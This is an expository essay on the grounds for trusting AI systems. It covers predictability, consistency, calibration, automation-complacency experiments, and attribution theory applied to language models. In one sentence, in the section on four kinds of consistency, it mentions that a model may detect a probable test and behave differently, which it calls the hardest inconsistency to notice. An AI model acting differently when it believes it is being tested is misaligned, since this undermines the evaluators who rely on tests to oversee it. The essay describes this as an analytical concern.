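# Predictability and consistency as grounds for trusting AI systems

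## What do trust, predictability and consistency mean for an AI system?

Psychologists, engineers and philosophers study trust in AI systems, which is also a practical problem for the people who use them. A doctor has to decide whether to act on a program's reading of a scan, and a company has to decide whether to let a program answer its customers unsupervised. Few of these people can inspect how the program works, so they judge it by its past behavior. If it has behaved consistently, they tend to credit it with a lasting quality such as carefulness or honesty, and they expect it to show that quality in new cases.

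The inference goes from consistent behaviour to a stable disposition that explains it, and then to the claim that the disposition will operate in the new setting. A disposition is a lasting property that makes a thing behave in a certain way under certain conditions, as fragility makes a glass break when someone drops it. Psychologists call it a dispositional attribution when someone explains behaviour by such a property rather than by the circumstances.

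Most of the systems discussed here are language models, which are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Products such as ChatGPT add a chat window to a language model, or connect it to tools so it can carry out tasks.

### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling, a judgement or an act. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Later research has widely adopted this definition. Reliance, by contrast, is the behaviour of using a system's output or leaving a task to it.

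Trust in a system and reliance on it can differ because trust is only one influence on what people do. Lee and See borrow a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because they have no time to switch it on, or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect this decision. Conversely, people may rely on advice they say they trust less. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study, still a preprint, in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but shifted their judgements about equally after advice from either.

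Trust in an AI system and reliance on it should match what the system can do, so more of either is not good in itself. This match is usually called calibration. Confidence is well calibrated when it fits the actual rate of success, and the term applies both to a user's confidence in a model and to the model's stated confidence in its own answers. Lee and See describe failures from too much trust and from too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

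Trust can also be too coarse, as when someone applies a single opinion of a system to everything it does. Lee and See use "specificity" to mean how much a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions, and between times and situations. Someone whose trust is specific might let a language model summarise a contract but still check every date in the summary.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

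Some philosophers would object to using the word "trust" for AI systems. Baier's influential 1986 essay, *Trust and Antitrust*, argues that trusting people means depending on their good will, and not merely on their "dependable habits". Kant's neighbours, who used his regular routine as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down. Katherine Hawley replaces good will with commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of someone who eats the leftovers of a colleague who misjudges quantities and reliably brings too much lunch to work. That person relies on the colleague without trusting them, because the colleague never undertook to provide lunch. Nor does it make sense to feel betrayed by a shelf that gives way. Richard Holton's work likewise treats trust as something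 one agent has towards another. If trust requires good will or a commitment on the other side, and software has neither, then people can rely on software but cannot properly trust it. Pritchard (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* with an argument about belief. He argues that a trustworthy informant must at least present what it believes to be true, and that generative AI, in his view, does not understand its own output well enough to believe any of it. He concedes that some people dispute this last premise.

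Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* argues for a broader view of trust, in which one form of it is relying on something while putting its reliability out of mind. People hold that attitude towards ropes, the ground and their online calendars. Nguyen argues partly from ordinary usage, since climbers speak of trusting a rope and earthquake survivors say they no longer trust the ground. The Prindle Institute's *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?* grants that someone may feel betrayed by an alarm clock that fails before a flight, but denies that this feeling shows trust in the full sense. Usage does favour the broader view. Viehoff (2023) notes that people readily talk of trusting Google Maps, and Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The philosophical dispute was still open at the end of 2025, when Ferrario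 (2025) called its persistence "somewhat disheartening".

Whether we use the word "trust" matters less than the dispute suggests when we infer a system's future behaviour from its past behaviour. A record of steady conduct is evidence of dependable habits, and Baier distinguishes relying on those from trust. A reader who agrees with her can substitute what the philosopher Paul Faulkner calls predictive trust, which is reliance together with a belief that the other will do what they are relied on to do. Baier's distinction does matter in situations that nobody foresaw. Good will would carry over to them, because a person who wishes you well looks for a way to help when the routine breaks down, but a habit may not. People who see good will in a system that has only shown habits will therefore expect too much of it in unfamiliar situations.

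### Predictable, consistent, reliable

Predictability, consistency and reliability are different properties, though writers on trust often use the words interchangeably. Predictability is how well an observer can forecast what a system will do, including where it will fail. Consistency is how similarly a system behaves when a task is repeated or circumstances change, whether it behaves well or badly. Reliability is how regularly a system does what people want it to do under stated conditions.

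A stopped clock is perfectly consistent, because it always shows the same time, but it is useless as a clock. It is also predictable to anyone who knows it has stopped, though a visitor who looks at it once will misjudge the time.

Two translation programs that each get 95 sentences in 100 right are equally reliable, but their errors may not be equally predictable. Suppose one fails on every sentence with a double negative and only on those. Its users can learn to check the double negatives and leave the rest alone. If the other program's errors follow no pattern that anyone can find, its users have to check everything or accept the errors. A high success rate does not help much with this problem. If anything, it makes the problem worse, because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right and are then unprepared when it fails.

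Pritchard adds a case in which even the success rate is misleading. A parachute opens 99% of the time, but a design flaw means it nearly fails to open on every jump. He would call it statistically reliable but not safe, because an outcome is safe only if it could not easily have failed to occur. A sound parachute could have the same record of successful jumps, but it would take a smaller change in conditions to end the flawed one's run of successes, which matters to someone about to jump in unfamiliar weather.

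Predictability, unlike trust and consistency, depends on both the system and the person observing it. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, ties it to understanding, because users can predict what a machine will do if they understand how it works. He also notes that only a narrow subset of users can understand any given piece of software, and that it is essentially impossible to work out how a large neural network reached a decision. Language models are networks of this kind. Researchers have since learned to read some of what goes on inside such networks, but ordinary users have not, so they can rely only on a system's past behaviour and their assumptions about similar systems.

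Trust in an AI system depends heavily on what the observer assumes. According to Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues, in *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, an observer forms a mental model of how a task ought to go from the system's appearance, earlier dealings with it and knowledge of how the task is usually done. The more the system's behaviour differs from that model, the more uncertain the observer becomes. When the two agree, the observer takes the behaviour as a sign that the system has the inner qualities needed to succeed. A robot that pours water with smooth, human-like movements earns confidence that a jerky one does not, although smoothness may be a poor guide to whether it pours successfully.

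A system can become more predictable without changing, because its user has learned something, and it can become less predictable when a new user takes over. Bisconti and colleagues add that nobody would need to trust a system they could fully predict and control. People need trust only where their predictions are uncertain, which usually means beyond the cases already seen.

### Four kinds of consistency

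A language model can behave consistently in some respects and inconsistently in others.

Consistency across runs means giving the same response to the same input each time. Many systems lack it by design. A language model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every possible next token. Software converts these scores into probabilities proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature, and then draws a token at random with those probabilities. With only two candidates, scored 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the top candidate's chance approaches 100%. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

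Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling but not all variation in the output. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, in the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001 depending on which pair the machine adds first. The order in which a model's sums run can depend on the type of chip and on how many other users' requests the server is processing at the same time. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied.

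Consistency across wordings means giving the same answer to inputs that ask for the same thing. Answers can differ even without any randomness, because a model receives "Which city is Australia's capital?" and "What is the capital of Australia?" as different sequences of tokens, and nothing in its design guarantees the same answer to both. Training makes agreement likely for common questions, but it gives less assurance when someone reorders the facts in a long problem or adds an irrelevant remark.

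Consistency across situations is harder to define, because some differences are wanted. A question about the dose of a medicine may deserve one answer for a nurse and another for a child. Observers hope that the principle behind the answers stays constant, for instance that the system does not invent facts, whoever is asking and whatever the task. A model gets information about its situation from its context, which is all the text it is given, including the earlier conversation, documents, tool results, and instructions that the company running the service adds and the user usually does not see. A change in any of these can change the model's behaviour. A model's reasoning or internal states sometimes show that it has detected a probable test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves differently as a result, that inconsistency is the hardest kind for a tester to notice.

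An AI system is consistent over time if it behaves the same way next month as it does today. A model's parameters, the numbers set during training, do not ordinarily change through use, so a given version does not wear out. But the provider can change the service overnight by replacing the model with a newer version under the same product name, rewriting the hidden instructions or adding a filter. A user's experience with the old arrangement is then evidence about a system that is no longer running.

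A system can be consistent in one of these senses but not in another. A model at temperature zero may give nearly identical answers to the same prompt and still change its answer when someone rephrases the question. Ordinary use reveals little of this, because most people ask a question once, in one wording, and keep the answer. A user can be satisfied with a system for months without observing whether it is consistent in any of the four senses.

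### Two generalisations

A model's behaviour may or may not carry over to new situations from those in which developers trained it or people observed it. This is behavioural generalisation, and it depends on what the model learned in training and on how the new inputs differ from the old. A difference between the inputs on which people tested a system and those it receives in use is called a distribution shift. Observers generalise separately when they use what they have seen a system do to predict what it will do next, and their predictions depend on their own assumptions.

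Those assumptions come largely from experience with people. Someone who sees a colleague solve a difficult integral can safely suppose that she can add up a restaurant bill, because people who have the first skill also have the second. A given model may have one without the other. An observer can judge the integral correctly, and the model can behave exactly as its training made it behave, yet the inference from one skill to the other can still be wrong. The same is true of character. A person who has been scrupulous about small sums is, other things being equal, more likely to be scrupulous about large ones, but it takes evidence to show that a program's conduct is consistent in that way.

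Philosophers have begun to debate whether a good track record is enough to justify trust in an AI system. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) defends Baron's claim that people can appropriately trust AI systems nobody can explain, provided that they have a sound inductive basis, against Fan, who holds that the opacity of such systems rules it out. Much depends on that condition. A thousand good answers are a sound basis for expecting another good answer to the same kind of question from the same version under the same conditions. For other kinds of question, versions or conditions, the observer needs some reason to think that whatever produced those answers is still at work and will produce the same sort of behaviour. It is still an open question when the way a model generalises justifies extrapolating from its record.

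## Why do people rely on machines they can predict?

A user who knows where a machine fails can work around its failures. People therefore have a practical reason to prefer predictable machines, whatever they think of a machine's character. A less accurate machine is sometimes the better choice because its failures are easier to predict.

### Three assistants

Suppose a user gives an AI assistant 100 tasks and has time to check ten results. A check always reveals any error, and the user then corrects it. Assistant A gets ten tasks wrong, the only ten that involve reading a table. Assistant B also gets ten wrong, but at random. Assistant C gets five wrong at random.

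With A, the user checks the ten tables and no errors remain. With B and C, ten checks cover only a tenth of the tasks. On average, B's user catches one error and misses nine, while C's user catches half an error and misses 4.5. A's user therefore ends up with better work than C's, even though A is right 90% of the time and C 95%.

If e errors fall at random among n tasks, k checks leave e(1 − k/n) errors on average. If the errors are exactly the tasks of one recognisable kind, k checks leave e − k until none remain. The average number of errors left therefore depends on how much the user can check:

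| Checks | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.5 | 4.75 |
| 6 | 4 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A user who can make five checks or fewer should choose C, because too many of A's errors would go uncorrected. With six or more checks, A is better. But if checking takes so little effort that the user checks everything, the user will correct every error with either assistant, and C is better again because it makes only five errors to correct.

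A's advantage also depends on the user seeing what the ten tasks have in common. If A fails on words that were rare in its training text, most users could not recognise the pattern, and for them A is no better than B. Even a visible pattern takes time to learn, and users usually leave a few errors uncorrected before they learn it. A software update can also change the pattern.

The ranking can also reverse when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a check catches only nine errors in ten. Ten checks then leave one error with A and about 4.55 with C. If a mistake in a table does ten times as much harm as one of C's average mistakes, A does more than twice as much harm as C. Knowing where the most harmful errors are helps a great deal, but it may not be enough if the user can't reliably fix them.

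### Faults in a simulated dairy

A sensible user would want their trust in a machine to follow its predictability. Some of the best-known experiments on whether people's trust really does this use a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk heated to between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output, cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible, and can set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

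*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment in which Lee and Moray had participants run a plant of this kind for 60 trials over three days. Participants could set each of two pumps and a heater to manual or automatic control, and they rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply after each fault.

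Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as depending on trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In a model like this, the effect of a fault fades gradually. As a hypothetical example, if a fault lowers trust by two points and 80% of any loss carries over to the next trial, 1.6 points of the loss remain after one trial and 1.28 after two.

A sudden fault makes a pump both less accurate and harder to predict, so Lee and Moray's two faults don't show which change reduced trust. Lasting faults are more informative. Lee and See report that trust declines after a lasting fault begins, then stops declining once operators understand the fault and learn to accommodate it. The pump is still as inaccurate as before, so its accuracy can't explain why the decline ends. Operators may stop losing trust because they can predict the pump better, or because they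 get better results by compensating for the fault.

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), Muir and Moray compared the effects of constant and variable errors on trust. A pump delivered exactly the flow that the operator requested, or missed it by a constant or variable error. The experimenters manipulated the display of the flow rate in the same three ways. The six participants, all male engineering students, trusted the exact pump most, the pump with a constant error less, and the pump with a variable error least. Their trust in the display followed the same order.

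Lee and See cite this experiment and a later one as evidence that a small unpredictable fault can affect trust more than a large constant one. If they are right, predictability matters to trust separately from accuracy, because operators can trust a machine more even when its error is larger. This would make sense, since an operator can compensate for a constant error. An operator who knows that a pump always delivers 10% too much can request 20 litres a second to get 22, but no request guarantees 22 litres a second from a pump with a random error, even a small one.

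But the evidence is weaker than the argument. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment twice with Japanese students. The constant error was 10% of the requested flow. The variable error came from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the request, with a standard deviation of 2%, which makes the average miss about 1.6%. The constant error was about six times as large as the typical variable one, which made this a demanding test of whether predictability matters more than the size of an error.

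The first replication had twelve male participants, and Lee dropped three of them from the analysis because they let the plant crash. With an accurate display, trust in the pump averaged 83.8 out of 100 when the pump was exact, 80.2 when its error was constant and 84.9 when its error varied. These differences were not statistically significant. The second replication, with six women and six men, all engineering students, also found no effect of pump error on overall trust.

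Errors in the display did affect trust. In the first replication, overall trust averaged 83.0 with an accurate display and 74.9 with a randomly wrong one. In the second, participants rated both the pump's control and its display lower when the display's errors were random than when they were constant. These results give some support to the idea that predictability matters, though they concern the readings people get about a machine more than the machine's actions. Operators learn what the pump does largely from the display, so random errors in the readings make any regularity in the pump hard to see.

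Jieun Lee suggests that performance may explain why the original result for the pump did not replicate. In her first replication, participants scored 90.8 on average with the constant error and 95.1 with the variable one, and participants with higher scores tended to report more trust. The constant error was large enough to spoil more milk than the variable one, which may have offset any trust gained from its regularity.

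It's also possible that participants couldn't predict the constant error. Nine of the twelve noticed something was wrong, but they could not say how the control errors differed from the display errors. Lee also set the default flow at 20 litres a second, while a picture of the original plant shows 80. A 10% error is two litres at the lower setting and eight at the higher, so the original participants may have found the error easier to see. The original experiment had only six people and each replication's analysis had nine or ten, so neither result for the pump is strong evidence.

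The link from trust to reliance is also uncertain. Muir and Moray found that operators' trust in the automation correlated highly with their use of it. In Lee's first replication the correlation was 0.31, and in the second it was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Muir and Moray's participants left the pump on automatic about 12% of the time, compared with 64% and 27% in the replications. Operators' confidence in their own skill may explain part of this variation, since some may prefer to do the job themselves even when the machine is predictable.

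Yang and colleagues ran their own experiment with clearer feedback. They showed 75 adults a series of pictures and then asked them, 40 times, which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, participants answered alone, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid, which was correct 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant's group. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. A failure also reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong than when it was right.

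This experiment varied how often the aid was right, not how easily participants could foresee its errors, but it suggests one way predictability might increase trust. In the example above, A's user checks every table, so A's errors never spoil the final result. B makes just as many errors, but its user discovers most of them only after they have done harm. If harmful errors reduce trust the most, people will trust A more than B even though the two are equally accurate.

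### The cost of steadiness

People also watch a steady machine less closely. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) measured how this affects their ability to catch its failures in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. In a flight simulation, 24 adults simultaneously kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed the fuel in several tanks, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges for malfunctions. The experimenters told them the system was not completely reliable. When it missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge's pointer drifting and press a key.

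Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. In the constant condition, the system caught 14 in every block for half the participants and nine in every block for the other half. In the variable condition, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. After ten blocks, the experimenters switched the system off for two more.

Average accuracy was the same in the two conditions. Over the ten blocks, each participant in the variable condition had to catch 45 malfunctions that the automation missed. In the constant condition, half the participants had 20 to catch and half had 70, which also averages 45. The experiment therefore separates steadiness from accuracy much more cleanly than the early pump faults did.

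The two groups did about equally well in the first block. In every later block, the variable group caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the system had missed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the system stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but never caught up. Neither group was slower to respond or worse at the joystick and fuel tasks, so the variable group did not catch more malfunctions by neglecting its other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported the same difference in 1993 and found that it began after about 20 minutes under automatic control.

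Researchers call this loss of vigilance complacency. One explanation, which Parasuraman and colleagues took from the psychologist Ellen Langer, is that people form an opinion of a device when they first encounter it and stop questioning that opinion as long as the device behaves consistently. People keep reassessing a system if its performance varies.

Attention must also be part of the explanation. In the 1993 results, participants who only had to monitor the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability was constant. People with several tasks can't watch everything, so they look away from whatever seems to be working without their help. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also gives attention a central role. It finds complacency in both experts and novices, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

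Checking a reliable machine less often can be reasonable. If checking takes effort c and an unnoticed failure does harm L, measured on the same scale, checking is worthwhile only when the chance that it will catch a failure is greater than c/L. Lee and See mention a proposal by Moray that operators follow a rule of this sort, and so miss some failures for good reason. The proposal fits the experiment poorly, though, because participants in the constant condition whose system missed seven malfunctions in every block did not detect a significantly larger share of them than those whose system missed two. People who were weighing effort against risk should have watched the worse system more closely. With so few participants in each half of the group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but there is no sign of a large one.

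Complacency can also reinforce itself. Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted automation, the less they monitored it. An operator who monitors less sees fewer faults, and so has less reason to lower their trust. Interrupting this cycle seems to help. Lee and See describe an experiment where participants took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes and afterwards caught substantially more of the automation's failures.

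Participants in the constant condition could learn how often the system failed, but not which malfunction it would miss next. They were like the users of B and C, who know an error rate but can't tell where the errors will occur. The experiment shows that a steady error rate is dangerous, but it doesn't show that people grow careless about failures they can recognise in advance.

A's user faces a different danger. If they have learned to check only tables, their checks will miss it if A starts to fail on some of the other 90 tasks. Tan and colleagues study automation that deteriorates in this way, without any signal of the change, so operators have to infer the decline from a few scattered errors.

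Such a decline is hard to see even for someone who checks a wide range of tasks. Suppose C's error rate doubles from 5% to 10% and its user checks ten tasks at random. The chance that all ten are correct falls from 60% to 35%, so the user could easily miss the decline. It would be sensible to use most checks on known weaknesses and keep a few for tasks that have never caused trouble.

### Learning where an AI adviser fails

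People who use AI advice often decide case by case whether to accept an answer or override it. To decide well, they need some idea of the system's error boundary, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Assistant A's boundary simply separates tables from everything else, but real boundaries are usually messier.

Suppose A's ten errors still all involve tables, but the 100 tasks now include m tables, some of which A reads correctly. Checking ten tables leaves 10(1 − 10/m) errors on average. That is about 4.4 errors with 18 tables, slightly better than the 4.5 that C leaves, but about 4.7 with 19 tables, which makes C the better assistant. A warning such as "be careful with tables" is therefore useful only if the assistant gets a large share of the tables wrong. "Be careful with anything complicated" may cover half of the tasks, in which case it helps the user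 very little.

A boundary also has to be simple enough to learn from experience. Suppose a task can have any of 16 features, such as containing a table or a negation, and each feature is present in half of the tasks. The assistant fails whenever one particular feature is present. After each failure, a careful user can rule out every feature that was absent from the task, which is about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After five failures, fewer than one of the 15 wrong candidates is left on average, so the user has probably found the cause. But if the assistant also makes occasional random errors, this method becomes unreliable, because a single random error on a task without the feature would lead the user to rule out the true cause. Real users don't keep records of which features were present in each failure, so they will need more examples or settle for a plausible guess.

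People also need to find out when an answer was wrong. Operators of the pasteurising plant could see the milk go to waste, and Yang and colleagues told their participants after every trial whether the final answer was right. Someone who asks a language model to summarise a long report usually gets no such feedback, so they may never discover an error in the summary or learn from it where the model fails.

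Users can ask a question again and see whether the answers agree. If the question has only one right answer, two different answers can't both be correct, so comparing them is an easy way to find out where to check. It can also help users recognise errors that had looked random.

Suppose B has a 10% chance of getting a task wrong on each independent attempt, and never gives the same wrong answer twice on the same task. The user runs all 100 tasks twice. Both answers are right on about 81 tasks and disagree on the other 19, which include all of the roughly ten errors from the first run. If the user checks ten of those 19, about 4.7 errors remain, whereas checking ten tasks at random would leave nine. B is almost as useful as C because the user can see where its answers are inconsistent.

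But many errors repeat. If B misunderstands ten of the tasks in the same way every time, both runs produce the same wrong answers. The user then has no disagreements to guide the ten checks, and nine errors remain, as before. The user may even be worse off, because two matching answers look like confirmation.

Showing people where a model's answers conflict might therefore both reduce their trust and improve their decisions. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance, and two conflicting answers are a clear sign of incompetence. A company that wants its product to seem trustworthy has some reason to show one answer and hide the variation, even though the variation may be the user's best available clue about what to check.

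## How do people infer a system's character from its behaviour?

A user who knows that an assistant misreads tables can check the tables without believing anything about its character. But users keep bringing new tasks, and a record of past ones may be little help. If users decide that the assistant is careful, they can use that judgment to predict how it will handle an unfamiliar task.

People judge each other in much the same way. In 1965 the social psychologists Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed that observers pay most attention to behaviour that seems intentional, and infer a trait when the behaviour corresponds to a motive. Someone who sees a man act in a friendly way concludes that he is a friendly person. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory in Psychology* explains that this lets the observer predict what he will do later. A language model that gives reasons for declining a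 request looks much more like an agent with motives than a milk pump does.

### Acts, qualities and motives

The best-known account of how trust in someone's actions becomes trust in their qualities comes from research on couples. *Trust Scale* (Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, 1985) contains 17 statements about a partner for people to rate. Five concern predictability, such as whether the partner behaves consistently from day to day. Five concern dependability, meaning the qualities that justify confidence in the partner when there is a risk of getting hurt. The other seven concern faith, which is confidence that the partner will keep caring whatever happens.

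One of the dependability statements is that the partner would not cheat even with an opportunity and no chance of getting caught. Past conduct can't establish this directly, because the person rating the partner would never hear about the occasions that matter. The rater has to rely on a belief about what the partner is like. Some of the faith statements go further and concern decisions and situations the couple has never faced.

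Rempel and colleagues thought that trust between partners develops in stages. People first go by what their partner does. Later they trust the person rather than the acts, and eventually they feel secure about a future for which they have no direct evidence.

Muir applied this theory to machines in 1994, combining it with the sociologist Bernard Barber's list of what people expect of one another, which includes technical competence. In the resulting table, which Jieun Lee reproduces, a user's expectation of competence starts as a belief that the machine's behaviour is predictable, becomes a belief that it has "a dependable nature", and ends as a belief that it will stay dependable. Muir predicted that users of an unfamiliar machine would go through these stages in that order.

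Lee and See describe three grounds for trust in automation: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done. Process is how it works, and whether that way of working suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Unlike trust based on performance, trust based on process is placed in the agent rather than in its particular actions. People form it by inferring lasting qualities from what the agent has done.

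The user of a language model usually has to judge how it works from what it does, as people do with each other, whereas an engineer can explain an ordinary controller's algorithm to its operator.

Purpose is harder to carry over from people to machines. Lee and See point out that loyalty and benevolence depend on intention, and that automation has no intentions, though it embodies those of its designers. Writing in 2004, long before conversational language models, they add that people may attribute motives to a machine as it becomes more sophisticated and takes on human features such as speech.

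What people infer also affects how easily they lose trust. Lee and See report that trust can be quite stable when it rests on several grounds and volatile when it rests on only one. Trust based on an understanding of the agent's motives is less fragile than trust based only on its record. A user who believes a model is careful may therefore treat a wrong answer as a lapse, while someone who has only seen a run of right answers has no such reason to excuse it.

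### Does trust develop in that order?

Muir and Moray tested the predicted sequence in their simulated pasteurising plant. Participants rated the machine's predictability and dependability, their faith in it, and their overall trust. Overall trust was best predicted by faith at first, later by dependability, and finally by predictability, the reverse of the order Muir had expected.

Lee and See explain the reversal by noting that operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they had seen much of its performance, so they could trust its purpose first. On this view, performance, process and purpose are levels of abstraction rather than stages, and people base their trust on whichever level they know something about.

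Lee and See's explanation seems to fit how people meet AI products. Someone who opens a chatbot for the first time has usually heard what it is for but may never have seen it answer a question. They also bring general beliefs about machines. According to Alarcon and Capiola's *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), these beliefs matter particularly when a user has little information about the system. But Lee and See's explanation could fit almost any order unless researchers measure or control what users know at each point.

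The original order did not hold up when Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant. The percentages below show how much of the variation in overall trust each rating explained on its own, among the nine participants in the analysis:

| When participants gave the ratings | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| First training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
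| Last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| Main experiment, with no faults | 69% | 90% | 52% |

*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* describes two further experiments with the plant, the second with engineering students like those in the original. In both, dependability was the best initial predictor of trust, and predictability and faith became important later. These results support neither Muir's prediction nor the order she and Moray found.

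Jieun Lee also varied how much drivers knew about a partly automated car before they used it in a simulator. Dependability was again the best predictor of trust overall. If people's initial information determines which ground for trust comes first, we might expect the best predictor to vary more with what drivers knew, although telling drivers more about a car isn't the same as telling them its purpose.

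Given how Lee's questions were worded, the answers probably don't show that people credit a machine with a lasting quality almost immediately. Lee measured dependability by asking how far participants could "count on the pump to do its job", and overall trust by asking how far they trusted the pump. These are nearly the same question, so it's not surprising that the answers agreed, and neither mentions a lasting quality. The faith question, about whether the pump would cope with other states of the system in the future, is closer to what Muir's theory is about.

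The statistics show which rating best separates people with high trust from people with low trust at a given moment, not what any one person inferred first. At two of the four points in the table, ratings of predictability and dependability were also so closely related that Lee had to analyse them separately. With so few participants, a ranking of such similar measures could easily change.

The theory about couples is less well supported than its influence suggests. In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, a retrospective written 40 years later, Rempel calls the 1985 study "seriously under-powered", meaning it had too few participants to give reliable results. The study grew out of his undergraduate thesis, and he would treat its findings as preliminary. He also says there is still little research on how trust develops.

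There is better evidence that people's interpretations of behaviour matter. Rempel describes a 2004 analysis, done with Paul Miller, of two years of data on couples. Partners who were willing to credit the other with good motives, even after what they saw as bad behaviour, tended to become more trusting, while those who were unwilling tended to become less so. How partners interpreted a conflict explained these changes better than what had happened in it. Trust and charitable interpretation also reinforced each other, so it's hard to say which was the cause.

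Acts, qualities and motives are still worth separating as grounds for trust, even though nobody has shown that trust develops through them in a fixed order. A person may trust a machine on all three grounds within a minute of first using it. The more practical problem is whether the behaviour they have seen is good evidence that the machine has the quality they infer.

### The model or the request?

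Suppose a user asks a language model for a journal article showing that Vikings ate rye bread. Language models sometimes invent references that look real, but this one replies that it knows of no such article and won't make one up. The user wants to know whether the model is honest about sources or declined because of something about this request.

The social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people infer the cause of behaviour from what changes along with it. His covariation model uses three comparisons, which can be applied to an AI system that declines to invent a citation. Consistency is whether the system declines each time it gets that request. Distinctiveness is whether it declines only that request, so distinctiveness is low if the system also declines to invent court cases and quotations. Consensus is whether other AI systems decline the request too.

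| Same request again | Requests for other sources | Other models, same request | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | Declines | Invent an article | The model |
| Declines | Invents sources | Decline | The request |
| Declines | Invents sources | Invent an article | Something specific to this model and this request |
| Declines | Declines | Decline | A quality the models share, or requests that make declining easy |
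| Sometimes declines | Either | Either | Chance or passing circumstances |

If the request ended with "if there isn't one, just say so", for example, almost any model might decline, so the answer would be poor evidence of honesty. If only this model declines, and only when asked about Viking bread, its developer may have corrected it after a complaint about that example.

Consistent refusals alone don't show whether the model or the request explains them. A user could repeat the question 50 times, get the same answer every time and still not know which is responsible. To find out, the user has to ask for other sources and try other models. Few people do either, so they tend to be left comparing one model's answers to the same question, which is the least informative comparison for judging the model's character.

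Comparing models is less informative than comparing people because developers often train their models on similar text with similar methods. If every model declines to invent a reference, they may all have the same disposition, or the request may have made declining easy. Harder requests would help separate these explanations. For example, a user could say that a deadline is close and any reference will do, then see which models still decline.

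Users can also mistake the effect of a hidden instruction for a quality of the model. A company may tell its chatbot never to give a reference that a search hasn't found. The chatbot then doesn't invent sources, whatever the topic, while other companies' chatbots invent them freely. By Kelley's test this looks like a quality of the model, but it may disappear when the same model runs in another product without the instruction. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) note in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* that Kelley also held that one cause counts for less when other plausible causes are present. Users can't take an instruction into account in this way if they don't know about it.

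The user of this chatbot is right in a sense, because the product, which includes the instruction, does decline to invent sources. The user may never need to know why, but would be wrong to expect the same of the model outside this product.

### The argument in three premises

The reasoning from past behaviour to a new setting can be set out as follows:

1. The system has behaved consistently in the cases people have seen.
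2. A stable disposition is the best explanation of this behaviour.
3. The disposition will operate in the new setting.

Therefore, the system will behave in the same way in the new setting.

An observer can predict a model's behaviour without inferring its disposition when the next request is much like earlier ones. When the request is less familiar, the observer has to decide which similarities matter. For example, requests for a legal precedent and a journal article differ in subject, but the model might invent a source in response to either. The observer's belief about the model's disposition determines which of these facts matters, so the inference depends heavily on that belief.

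To infer a system's character from its past behaviour, observers need to be able to recognise exceptions. An invented reference can look just like a real one, so someone who never checks references could honestly report a perfect record for a model that invents a tenth of them. Observers also need cases in which the model could have failed. A hundred correct references to famous articles are weak evidence that a model won't invent references, because there was a real one to give each time.

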